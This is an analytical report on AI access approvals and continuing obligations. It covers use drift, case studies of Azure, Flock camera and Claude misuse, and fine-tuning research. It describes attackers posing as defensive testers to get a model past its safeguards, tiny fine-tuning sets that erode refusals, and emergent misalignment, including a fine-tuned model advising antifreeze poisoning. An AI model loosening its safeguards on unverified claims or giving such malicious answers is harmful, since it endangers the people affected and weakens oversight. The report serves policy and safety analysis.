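# One-time approval and continuing obligations when AI uses change after onboarding

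## What does a one-time approval cover, and what can change after it?

Companies that sell access to artificial intelligence often decide once, at the start, whether a customer may use a powerful model and for what. Governments and businesses make similar decisions about models before release and about finished systems before they go live. A one-time approval is a decision to let a customer, model or deployment go ahead, based on the facts at the time. A continuing obligation is a duty that lasts as long as the access or deployment does, such as reporting changes, accepting monitoring or going through another review.

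The provider develops or supplies the AI model or system, and the deployer puts it to use, as a bank does when it runs a customer-service chatbot on a model it rents. Onboarding is the process by which a provider accepts a customer and grants access, usually after checking the customer's identity and intended use. The approved scope is the set of users, purposes, systems and conditions that the approval covers. Use drift is a risk-altering change, after approval, in who uses the system, what they use it for, which tools it uses or whom it is used on. A clinic that gives its scheduling assistant to ten more receptionists, for example, probably hasn't caused use drift, because the risk is unlikely to change.

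### Customers, base models, fine-tuned models and deployments

Cybersecurity offers the clearest example of customer approval, because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. Providers block much of this work by default and loosen the blocks for vetted customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. For the lowest, meant for defensive work, an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes what its security team does, and attests to some basic account security. Anthropic aims to answer in two days. The middle tier covers penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. A testing firm must show evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published software flaw. A small firm without such proof can offer a registration at least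 a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier, which covers work such as testing power grids, together with the US government.

Nearly all of that evidence concerns who the applicant is and what it has already done. The only evidence about what it will do is its own description. OpenAI also requests identification and a professional use case in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for a similar programme, and warns applicants that it may want more information before or after granting access.

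A base model is the general-purpose model before anyone adapts it to a particular job. Its developer decides when to release it, based mostly on tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also evaluates models, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often on versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A June 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and states that it imposes no mandatory licence.

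The process has looked more like licensing in practice than it does in the order. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners in June at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is, in effect, an approval system. The Center is an advocacy group hostile to the administration, but the sequence of events supports much of this argument. It is harder to establish what evidence a developer must show, because *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the administration had still not published its framework in mid-October.

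Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. It is unclear who approves a model that a customer has fine-tuned. Anthropic's programme approves customers, and the executive order concerns models that developers are about to release. Neither names a person or body to approve the customer's version. The closest answer is a proposal in *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which treats the model as one component of a larger system and sends the decision back to a named authority when a change to that component undermines the evidence. Srivastava presents it as an untested specification, and nothing suggests that anyone has adopted it.

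The larger system is the deployment. Srivastava calls it a configured system: a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory, workflow, controls and operating context. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, another proposal, writes it as a list of six parts,

S = (M, D, A, H, C, U),

in which M stands for the model and D for its data, while A covers the actions open to the system, H the way people oversee it, C the controls that can restrain it or shut it down, and U the purpose it is meant to serve. The notation makes it plain that the same M can sit inside many different S. At present the deploying organisation mostly approves its own deployments, by whatever method it likes.

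The evidence for a deployment is typically a set of tests, which support less than people tend to assume. If a system fails zero times in n independent trials, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Srivastava calculates that it takes 29 trials without a failure to put the rate under 10%, and 2,995 to put it under 0.1%. The formula also assumes that the system is tested under the conditions in which it will be used.

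### What can change

One-time approval becomes unreliable when that last assumption, that conditions stay the same, stops being true. The arithmetic is still right, but it describes the system as it was before the change.

A customer's users, purpose and owner can all change after approval. Anthropic lets an administrator add users without a new application, up to 75 in the middle tier and 25 in the top tier. In those two tiers, the new users must belong to the team named in the application. The lowest tier has no default limit. Approval covers security work on the customer's own code, products and infrastructure, but work for the customer's clients needs a separate approval for each service. Anthropic's public guide has no rule for a change of owner, which may leave the staff, accounts and daily work unchanged.

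The system itself can also change after approval. Anthropic's tiers cover models "starting with" certain versions, which suggests that an approval carries forward to later and stronger ones. Changes to the system's tools and permissions may matter more than a change of model. A support agent that only explains a refund policy can at worst give wrong answers. If it is later given a tool that pays refunds, malicious instructions hidden in a document it reads might cause it to pay out money.

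A system's users and inputs can also change after approval. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists three ways that real-world conditions depart from the test set: the incoming data shift, users change their behaviour in response to the system's output, and people find unplanned uses. The paper gives Microsoft's 2016 Tay chatbot as an example of the last. A teacher drafting lesson plans and a programmer writing code can use the same model so differently that a single average score doesn't describe how well it works for either of them.

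Attackers can also learn new methods after approval, even if the provider, customer and model stay the same. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models it had already released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* gives Anthropic's account that the government was worried about reported methods of "jailbreaking" the models, or getting around their safeguards. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Even a sound test could have missed these methods if it was run before they came to light.

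### Deception, drift and takeover

A provider approves Tarn Security, a fictional company, to use a model with loosened safeguards to attack Tarn's own systems and find security holes before criminals do. Five months later, Tarn starts using the same access for paying clients. In month eleven, the founders sell the firm to a buyer the provider has never heard of. In month fourteen, a thief copies Tarn's API keys, the secret codes the provider uses to recognize Tarn's software, and starts using the model from elsewhere.

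Tarn told the truth when it applied. If it had already lined up clients and written "own systems only" on the form, it would have deceived the provider from the start. The change in month five is use drift, because the approval was right when the provider gave it and the facts changed later. The theft is a takeover, in which someone else acts under the approved customer's name and the customer may have done nothing differently.

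OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, the contract for the programme now called Daybreak, has a clause for each of these. False or misleading information on the application is a material breach. The customer must report material changes to what it submitted, and failing to do so is also a breach. A customer that suspects unauthorised use of its credentials must tell OpenAI immediately. The first clause depends on someone detecting the false information, while the other two depend on the customer reporting the problem, and a customer can't report unauthorised use it hasn't noticed.

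Some cases fit more than one category. A criminal group might buy Tarn for its access, in which case a lawful sale has the same effect as a theft. An applicant may half intend to take on clients and not mention it. The distinction is still useful because the remedies are so different. Lying calls for verification, changes in use after approval call for reporting and renewed review, and theft calls for account security and quick revocation.

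A stricter first check helps mainly against deception, because a check compares what the applicant says with facts that exist on the day. If the applicant is lying, a stricter check is more likely to find the mismatch. When Tarn applied, there were no clients, no buyer and no thief, so an investigator with ten times the budget would have reached the same correct conclusion.

"Mainly" leaves room for some help with theft. A provider can make account security a condition of entry. Anthropic asks customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will not accept long-lived keys even in its lowest tier. OpenAI required individual members to have a hardware security key, a physical device for signing in, by 1 October 2026 to keep their access. These conditions work only while customers meet them, so a provider that checks only once gets little protection.

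### Five instruments

The first check is the examination at onboarding or before release. Everything else on the list is there to cover what that examination cannot detect.

A periodic review repeats the check on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone knows of a change, but it may catch changes late. If changes happen at random times and reviews are yearly, a change goes unnoticed for six months on average and nearly twelve at most.

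A re-trigger rule states which event, measurement or date reopens an approval. In Srivastava's version, the response depends on the size of the change and on how heavily the old evidence relied on the altered part. If that reliance is critical, a patch requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds, a minor change requires a new test, and a major change voids the evidence. If it is peripheral, even a major change requires only a review. The rule works only if somebody learns of the event, and many small changes can add up to a large one without any of them triggering it. Srivastava does not solve the problem of accumulated change, but suggests that organisations set their own limit on it.

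Monitoring is the automated or human examination of actual use as it happens. If a provider has agreed by contract not to store a customer's prompts and outputs (zero data retention), it has little earlier use to review when a pattern emerges late. Anthropic therefore requires data retention from members of its programme by default, with exemptions for some organisations' internal work. Monitoring also produces false positives, which are harmless uses flagged as harmful. These are common in security work because legitimate activity closely resembles criminal activity.

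An approval that expires ends on a set date unless someone renews it. If everyone forgets the renewal, access stops, whereas access continues after a forgotten periodic review. Srivastava suggests a maximum of 90 days for the riskiest systems and up to a year for the least risky, but these figures are illustrations and not derived from data. Saparning's proposed certificates carry an expiry date, a scope and a revocation status, so the issuer can also end them early.

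For Tarn, the instruments divide up as follows.

| Instrument | Client work, month 5 | Sale, month 11 | Stolen keys, month 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | No | No | No, but it can demand safer keys |
| Periodic review | Yes, at the next date | Yes, if reviewers look up the owner | Probably too late |
| Re-trigger rule | Yes, if Tarn reports it | Yes, if Tarn or a company register reveals it | Yes, if Tarn notices and reports it |
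| Continuous monitoring | Perhaps | Hardly | Best chance |
| Expiring approval | Yes, at renewal | Yes, if the renewal form asks | No, but it can cap the damage |

The answer for client work is only "perhaps" because a request to probe a web server reads much the same whoever owns the server. The provider would need to know which systems belong to Tarn to tell that a target belongs to someone else. Anthropic makes this a little easier by having customers keep internal work and client traffic in separate workspaces, but that depends on customers sorting their work honestly.

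Monitoring is unlikely to reveal the sale, at least at first, because the same testers keep typing the same things, but paperwork is more likely to. OpenAI's form begins with the organisation's identity, so a sale would often count as a material change that Tarn has to report, and a reviewer with access to a company register could find it without Tarn's help.

The theft, by contrast, leaves the paperwork in order, but the traffic may suddenly come from a new place, at odd hours or in unusual volume. If the provider reviews Tarn every twelve months, the next review is in month twenty-four, ten months after the theft. A key that expires after seven days would end the thief's access much sooner, unless the thief can issue new keys from Tarn's account.

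## How have approved customers come to use AI and cloud services in riskier ways?

Each of Tarn Security's changes had a date and a clear cause. Real cases are less clear, partly because the provider and its critics often disagree afterwards about what the provider had approved. The best-documented case involves Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sells Israel's Ministry of Defense software, professional services, AI services such as translation, and storage and computing on Azure, its cloud platform. Microsoft (2025) describes this as a standard commercial relationship, under terms of service that apply to every customer and prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Unit 8200, the military's signals-intelligence unit, was one of the users inside the ministry. Its commander at the time, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella,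 in late 2021.

Accounts of that meeting differ. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* is one version of an August 2025 joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, based on 11 sources and leaked Microsoft documents. It reports that Sariel won Nadella's support for a customised, segregated area of Azure to hold the unit's intelligence. Microsoft told the reporters that the purpose was cybersecurity, that the unit wanted to test how well Azure protected data, and that Nadella was in the room for ten minutes.

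According to the investigation, the unit had previously used its own servers to store the phone calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it classed as suspects. From 2022, it used Azure to store the calls of millions. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the documents don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

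Journalists discovered this with help from people inside both organisations. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft had announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. The Guardian published its report on 6 August. Microsoft then brought in the law firm Covington & Burling, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, more than three and a half years after engineers from the two organisations had started designing the system.

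Microsoft said in its May statement that it could not see software running on a customer's own servers, or the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. It also chose not to open the customer's files. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not access customers' content in this type of investigation, and he credited the Guardian's sources with information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

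But the evidence that persuaded Microsoft came from its own business records. Smith lists financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and mentions the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Most of those records presumably existed in May too, but Microsoft had no precise allegation to check them against until August.

Another general review would probably not have caught this sooner, since Microsoft had just carried one out and cleared the customer. A rule tied to billing data would have had a better chance. Microsoft meters storage by volume and region without reading the contents, so the rule could reopen the approval of any military or intelligence customer whose storage grows past a set multiple. If the Guardian's reporting is right, Unit 8200 gave Microsoft an even earlier signal when it said it intended to move up to 70 percent of its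 data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. The rule would only have led Microsoft to ask what the unit was storing. The unit could have refused to answer, and Microsoft would then have had to decide in 2022 whether to serve it anyway.

This may not have been drift. One intelligence source told the reporters that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary heard that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out", the source said. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) relays a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft investigated whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use, and that the subsidiary's head was leaving after the inquiry. If local staff understood the plan from the beginning, the use may have changed very little after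 approval. Headquarters would then have approved something it did not understand, and a way for employees to raise the alarm would matter more than a rule about storage growth.

Microsoft's planned changes cover both possibilities. In its June 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises stricter review before national-security contracts, an anonymous reporting channel for employees, and periodic reviews of how its policies apply given an "evolving scope of work". Microsoft also promises to re-examine the triggers for extra due diligence, but gives no threshold for any of them. The factual findings were the same as in September, and neither Microsoft nor its lawyers had ever looked at the content.

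By the time Microsoft acted, the archive was large and could be moved. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, cites Israeli military officials who told local media that the unit had backed up the data before the cut-off and had lost no operational capability. The Guardian's sources said that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to The Decoder. Detection in early 2022 would have been much more useful, because there was no archive to move then.

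### Flock Safety and immigration enforcement

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph every passing car. AI software turns the images into text that police can search by number plate, make, colour or even bumper stickers. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, reports that the company has more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states. Each police department controls its own cameras, which Flock calls a network, and decides whether to share them with particular agencies, its state or the whole country. Flock told a US senator that 75% of its police customers had joined the national lookup, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

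Flock approves a police department as a customer, and a town approves the cameras. The towns mostly had local crime in mind. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, the May 2025 article that started the controversy, notes that Flock marketed the system mainly to small towns, for things like carjackings and missing people.

The purpose of some searches then changed. Logs from the police department in Danville, Illinois, contained more than 4,000 nationwide and statewide lookups that police had made at the federal government's request, as an informal favour to federal officers, or with a possible immigration focus. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, had no contract with Flock, but local officers were searching on its behalf. Some entries from President Biden's term also mentioned ICE, but every search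 with "immigration" listed as the reason came after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

This is a very clear case of use drift. The officers, their departments, the system and the type of query had not changed, but the searches now served a purpose that many of the towns had never discussed. In some places this was also illegal. Illinois, for example, forbids police to share license plate data for immigration enforcement, as the magazine Reason pointed out at the time.

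Anonymous researchers found the searches through a public records request and passed them to 404 Media, about four months after the inauguration. The departments could have found them first, because Flock offers each one two monthly reports. One covers searches by the department's own officers, and the other covers outsiders' searches of its cameras. Both give the stated reason for each search. When the Washington researchers asked 48 agencies for these reports, the city of Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run either one. Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused to release the reports on outside searches, arguing that the reports were not public records because their agencies had not reviewed them.

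Monitoring is the obvious tool, and in this case it mostly meant reading an existing log. Berkeley's police did this in their own audit in July 2025 and found that outside agencies had searched the city's data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP" (Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency), according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026).

However, the logs quickly become hard to read by eye. The ACLU reports that outside agencies searched Virginians' driving histories more than 7 million times in twelve months, and that 3,000 of those searches, or roughly one in 2,300, were immigration-related. A keyword search would find them in seconds, as long as officers enter their real reasons.

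#### Changes that Flock made itself

The Washington researchers also found that between May and August 2025 the Border Patrol, which is part of CBP, searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had never explicitly authorised it. At least eight other agencies in the state appear to have shared their cameras with the Border Patrol directly.

A Colorado news outlet revealed the federal access that August. Flock's chief executive, Langley (2025), then acknowledged in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that the company had run pilots with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations, that some of its public statements had been inaccurate, and that it had not created distinct permissions for federal users. Flock now dates the CBP pilot from 9 May to 24 August 2025, which exactly matches the dates of the searches in the Washington logs.

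It is still unclear exactly how the Border Patrol gained access. The researchers could not determine whether some departments had opted into national sharing without realising what it would allow. Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) answers "No", denies that any hidden back door exists, and says that customers control who sees their data. The same page lists a two-month pilot in spring 2025 with Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE.

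The access lasted three and a half months. No monitoring of customers would have ended it sooner, because the customers had not changed. The towns needed a rule requiring the provider, Flock, to notify every network owner and ask for approval again before giving access to a new class of user.

Another incident looks similar in the logs, but the settings were wrong from the start rather than drifting over time. The Berkeley board describes a city where a statewide lookup feature had been on for 29 of 30 cameras since they were installed, without the city's permission. Someone checking the settings page on the first day could have caught this. More than 250 California agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. The police chief shut the cameras down in February 2026, and the council voted to end the contract three weeks later.

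#### The company's response

Flock has added many controls. In June 2025 it began blocking searches in Illinois and Colorado whose stated reason contained immigration or reproductive-health keywords, and later extended the blocks to other states. In August it removed federal agencies from statewide and national lookups. Since December 2025 users have had to give an offence type for every search, and since January 2026 a department has been able to turn off all federal sharing with one switch.

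The keyword blocks depend on the honesty of the person searching. Officers soon found that they could enter "investigation" or even "hehehe" as a reason, according to a later ACLU piece. Flock replaced the text box with a menu, which the ACLU says merely gave officers a list of acceptable reasons to pick from. That criticism seems fair, since a stated reason, like an onboarding application, is only as reliable as the person giving it.

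Some towns have withdrawn their approval. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports that Denver dropped Flock in February 2026 for a competitor with new rules on retention and federal sharing, and that the council of Lago Vista, a conservative town near Austin, voted unanimously in August to end its contract.

### A wildlife agency takes on immigration work

The police of Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission normally deal with conservation, endangered species and boating. They are also a Flock customer, and thousands of other agencies shared cameras with them. In August 2025 Governor Ron DeSantis enrolled nearly 800 of the commission's officers in 287(g), a federal programme that gives state and local police certain immigration powers.

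404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that in January 2026 a state wildlife conservation police agency made 38 searches that it labelled as immigration, each covering more than 5,000 networks. Flock had already removed federal agencies from the national lookup, but that safeguard did not block these searches because a state agency made them.

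David Covucci, a journalist who covers college sports, found the searches in a log from Ball State University in Indiana, whose campus cameras were among those searched. At least five months had passed since the enrolment.

A re-trigger rule would have worked better here than in any of the other cases, because the governor announced the change in a press release the day it happened. If agencies had agreed to reconsider sharing whenever a partner gained new legal powers, a review would have been due in August. It is less clear who should apply the rule. It's unrealistic to expect a university police force in Indiana to follow Florida's press releases, let alone those of every other agency on the network. Flock could send one notice to everyone, but it says it blocks immigration searches where state law forbids them and otherwise leaves the choice to customers. By that standard, the wildlife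 police stayed within their approved scope, and they exceeded it only relative to what a place like Ball State might have thought it was agreeing to.

Future cases like this may be harder to find because Flock has masked some fields in the logs, which it says protects officers and active investigations. 404 Media also reports that authorities have advised police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons.

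### Deputies who searched for people they knew

In August 2026 the sheriff's office in Bibb County, Georgia, arrested three former deputies and accused them of using Flock cameras to track people they had personal relationships with. The deputies had access to the cameras for police work. The sheriff's office had not changed its purpose for using the cameras, but the deputies had allegedly used them for personal reasons.

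Kantra (2026), in *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras*, reports that the sheriff credited Audit Assistance, a tool Flock had announced in April, with catching the deputies. The tool scans officers' searches for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of activity in the middle of the night, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This can expose misuse even when a deputy lies about the reason for a search, because it is hard to follow one person's car without searching for it repeatedly.

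The arrests came about four months after Flock announced the tool, so continuous monitoring was probably the right approach, but it would have been better if it had started earlier. How well the tool works in general is unknown. Flock keeps the criteria secret so that officers can't evade them, which also prevents outsiders from testing them. An expert interviewed by the Inquirer recommended "a healthy dose of skepticism" until there is evidence that the tool works as advertised.

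Flock is making its accountability tools mandatory for all police customers by the end of 2026. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* notes that many of the new controls still depend on the customer for enforcement. This works when a sheriff wants to catch rogue deputies, but not when an agency's leadership ordered the searches, as in Florida.

### Impostors

In other cases, the account holder never had an honest purpose, but the misuse can look like drift because an account that seemed harmless turns out to be dangerous.

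In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group that tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group had told the model that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was doing defensive testing.

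Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the operators began as real testers and changed their minds. Anthropic detected them through its own monitoring, and over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified victims where appropriate. The company does not give the campaign's start date, so it is unclear how long the campaign ran before it was detected.

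A stricter first check might have helped, since the operators would have had to forge the proof that Anthropic's verification programme now requires from penetration testers. But the benefit is smaller than it seems, because the operators told the lie that Anthropic describes to the model while they were working, and someone with ordinary access can tell the same lie without filling in the form. Faster monitoring is therefore the safer choice, ideally combined with a model that doesn't loosen its safeguards because of a user's unverified claim.

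The second example, distillation, is much larger and more contested. It means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of systematically extracting capabilities from American models since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which models each company targeted.

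The American providers had, in effect, approved a large number of separate customers that looked ordinary. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories, which it said had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Just Security. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy but honest programmer could easily reach. The providers publicly disclosed the copying more than a year after the US agencies say it began, although they may have noticed it much earlier.

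Associated Press (2026) reported that China hit back the day after the advisory. The agencies had said the copying probably took place with the Chinese government's awareness, so they were accusing Beijing as well as the companies.

If the allegation is right, the customer opened 24,000 accounts by deception, and a stricter check at onboarding would have helped more than in any other case here. Requiring proof of identity would not have made the copying impossible, but it would have made it more expensive, because the scheme needed many false identities and those cost money. The provider also has to look across accounts, because 700 exchanges on one account look innocent, and periodic reviews of individual customers would therefore have been of little use.

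Examples of accounts that served an honest customer for months before turning to misuse are harder to find among AI models than in policing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, grouped into seven areas of harm, such as fraud, surveillance and influence operations. One operation targeted roughly 50 organisations, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Grouping operations by harm is a sensible way to present threats, but it doesn't show whether an account used for fraud first belonged to a real business. The clearest 2026 examples of customers with a legitimate past are still the Florida wildlife police and the Bibb County deputies.

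### Kinds of failure, and the cases nobody has found

| Case | Kind of failure | Time before it came to light | Instrument most likely to catch it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 on Azure | Drift, or a use that headquarters never understood | About three and a half years | Re-trigger rule based on storage growth |
| Local police searching for ICE | Drift in purpose | About four months for searches marked "immigration" | Monitoring, by reading existing logs |
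| Border Patrol's access to Flock | Change by the provider | About three months | Re-trigger rule binding the provider |
| Statewide lookup left on | Wrong settings from the start | More than a year | First check of the settings |
| Florida wildlife police | Drift in the customer's role | At least five months | Re-trigger rule based on new legal powers |
| Bibb County deputies | Alleged misuse by individual users | Unclear | Monitoring of search patterns |
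| Espionage through Claude Code | Deception | Unclear | Faster monitoring |
| Accounts for copying outputs | Alleged deception | Over a year until public disclosure | Stricter first check, and monitoring across accounts |

The last column is a judgement made in hindsight, which favours re-trigger rules in particular. A rule about storage growth is easy to write once one knows that storage grew. A provider choosing its triggers in 2021 might have picked others, or picked so many that its staff stopped paying attention to them.

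The table also contains only cases that somebody discovered, so it is not a representative sample of what goes wrong. Some types of customer are more likely to be found out than others. Reporters and researchers could request Flock's search logs because American police departments are public bodies. The Unit 8200 case came to light because people leaked documents and talked to journalists. If a small commercial firm like Tarn starts working for clients, there is no public log to request and probably nobody who cares enough to leak. The absence of such firms from the table is therefore very weak evidence that they behave well.

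The times are also biased because the table includes only cases that have been discovered. It omits drift that has gone unnoticed for five years, for example, so the true average delay could be much longer than the recorded times.

Counts of banned accounts don't show how often customers turn to riskier uses after approval. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. That total combines people who lied at the start with any who changed later. It also depends on how much misuse there was and how hard Anthropic looked, so a higher figure next year could mean more attackers or better detection.

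No provider publishes how many of its approved customers have drifted outside their approved scope. A provider could estimate the number by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of them, using the formula for test failures in Srivastava's proposal. If it reviewed 300 customers and found no drift, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its approved customers had drifted, provided that the reviews reliably detect drift. Microsoft's May 2025 review is a reason to doubt that such reviews would be that reliable.

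## How much can fine-tuning change a model that passed its safety tests?

Microsoft's and Flock's customers put existing systems to new uses, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself, usually after its developer has finished testing it. It takes very little data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that small or harmless-looking datasets can undo a good part of a model's safety training, though the damage varies greatly from model to model.

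### Why the test result doesn't carry over

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that together set the probability of each next word. Fine-tuning adjusts these numbers so that the answers in the customer's examples become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises

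Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

Here θ is the original set of weights, and each example i consists of standing instructions sᵢ, a user's message uᵢ and the desired answer aᵢ. The developer ran its safety tests on the model with weights θ, but the customer deploys the one with weights θ + Δθ. The formula rewards better refund emails but has no term for refusing to help build a bomb, so nothing in the procedure prevents an adjustment that improves the emails and also weakens the refusals.

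Many fine-tuning jobs use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. This saves money, but the add-on can still affect the model's answer to any prompt, including prompts unrelated to the customer's task.

It is less obvious why harmless examples would weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that new training may overwrite earlier training, or that training for helpfulness pulls against training for harmlessness. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites research suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a sparse set of weights. If so, a refusal depends heavily on the model opening with something like "I can't help", and training on answers that all open helpfully would erode that tendency.

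*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights. A simple formula applied to the models' internal activity could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even where the models had become less likely to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the link between that internal signal and the refusal, which would explain why safeguards both break and recover easily. A tester therefore has to make harmful requests and read the answers, because a model that still distinguishes these requests internally may not refuse them.

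### What ordinary data did to the models of 2023

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two then-current models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They compiled 330 requests that the companies' policies prohibited, 30 in each of 11 categories, and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
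|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used different standing instructions with each dataset. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Stanford HAI (2024) notes in a policy brief on the work that the model also began complying with requests the examples did not cover, such as writing malware. Fine-tuning had apparently removed the safeguards on abilities the model already had.

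The results for Alpaca and Dolly are more worrying for approvals than the 88.8%. Both are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, which an honest customer might use, and one pass through either raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate more than fivefold. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories, so a short test that sampled other topics would have missed much of the damage.

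The researchers tried adding examples of proper refusals to the training data. Mixing 250 of them into Alpaca lowered the rate after training from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000, it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. Refusal examples helped more against the deliberately harmful data, but they never returned a model to its original rate.

These models are now very old. More recent experiments find the same kind of weakening, although mostly in small models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school maths problems, which have no obvious connection to safety, substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when training a model to answer harmless requests it wrongly refuses also makes it more willing to answer harmful ones. A business might well train its model this way.

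### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Qi's damaged models complied with harmful requests. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that some fine-tuned models gave malicious answers even to innocent questions. They called this emergent misalignment and published a version of the work in Nature in January 2026.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the answer contains an undisclosed security hole. None of the examples concerned violence or politics. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), when a user told the resulting model she'd had enough of her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

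After fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set, while the original model almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed lower rates, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the question asked for code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers had chosen the eight questions behind the 20% for their interesting answers, so 5.9% is probably the fairer estimate for GPT-4o.

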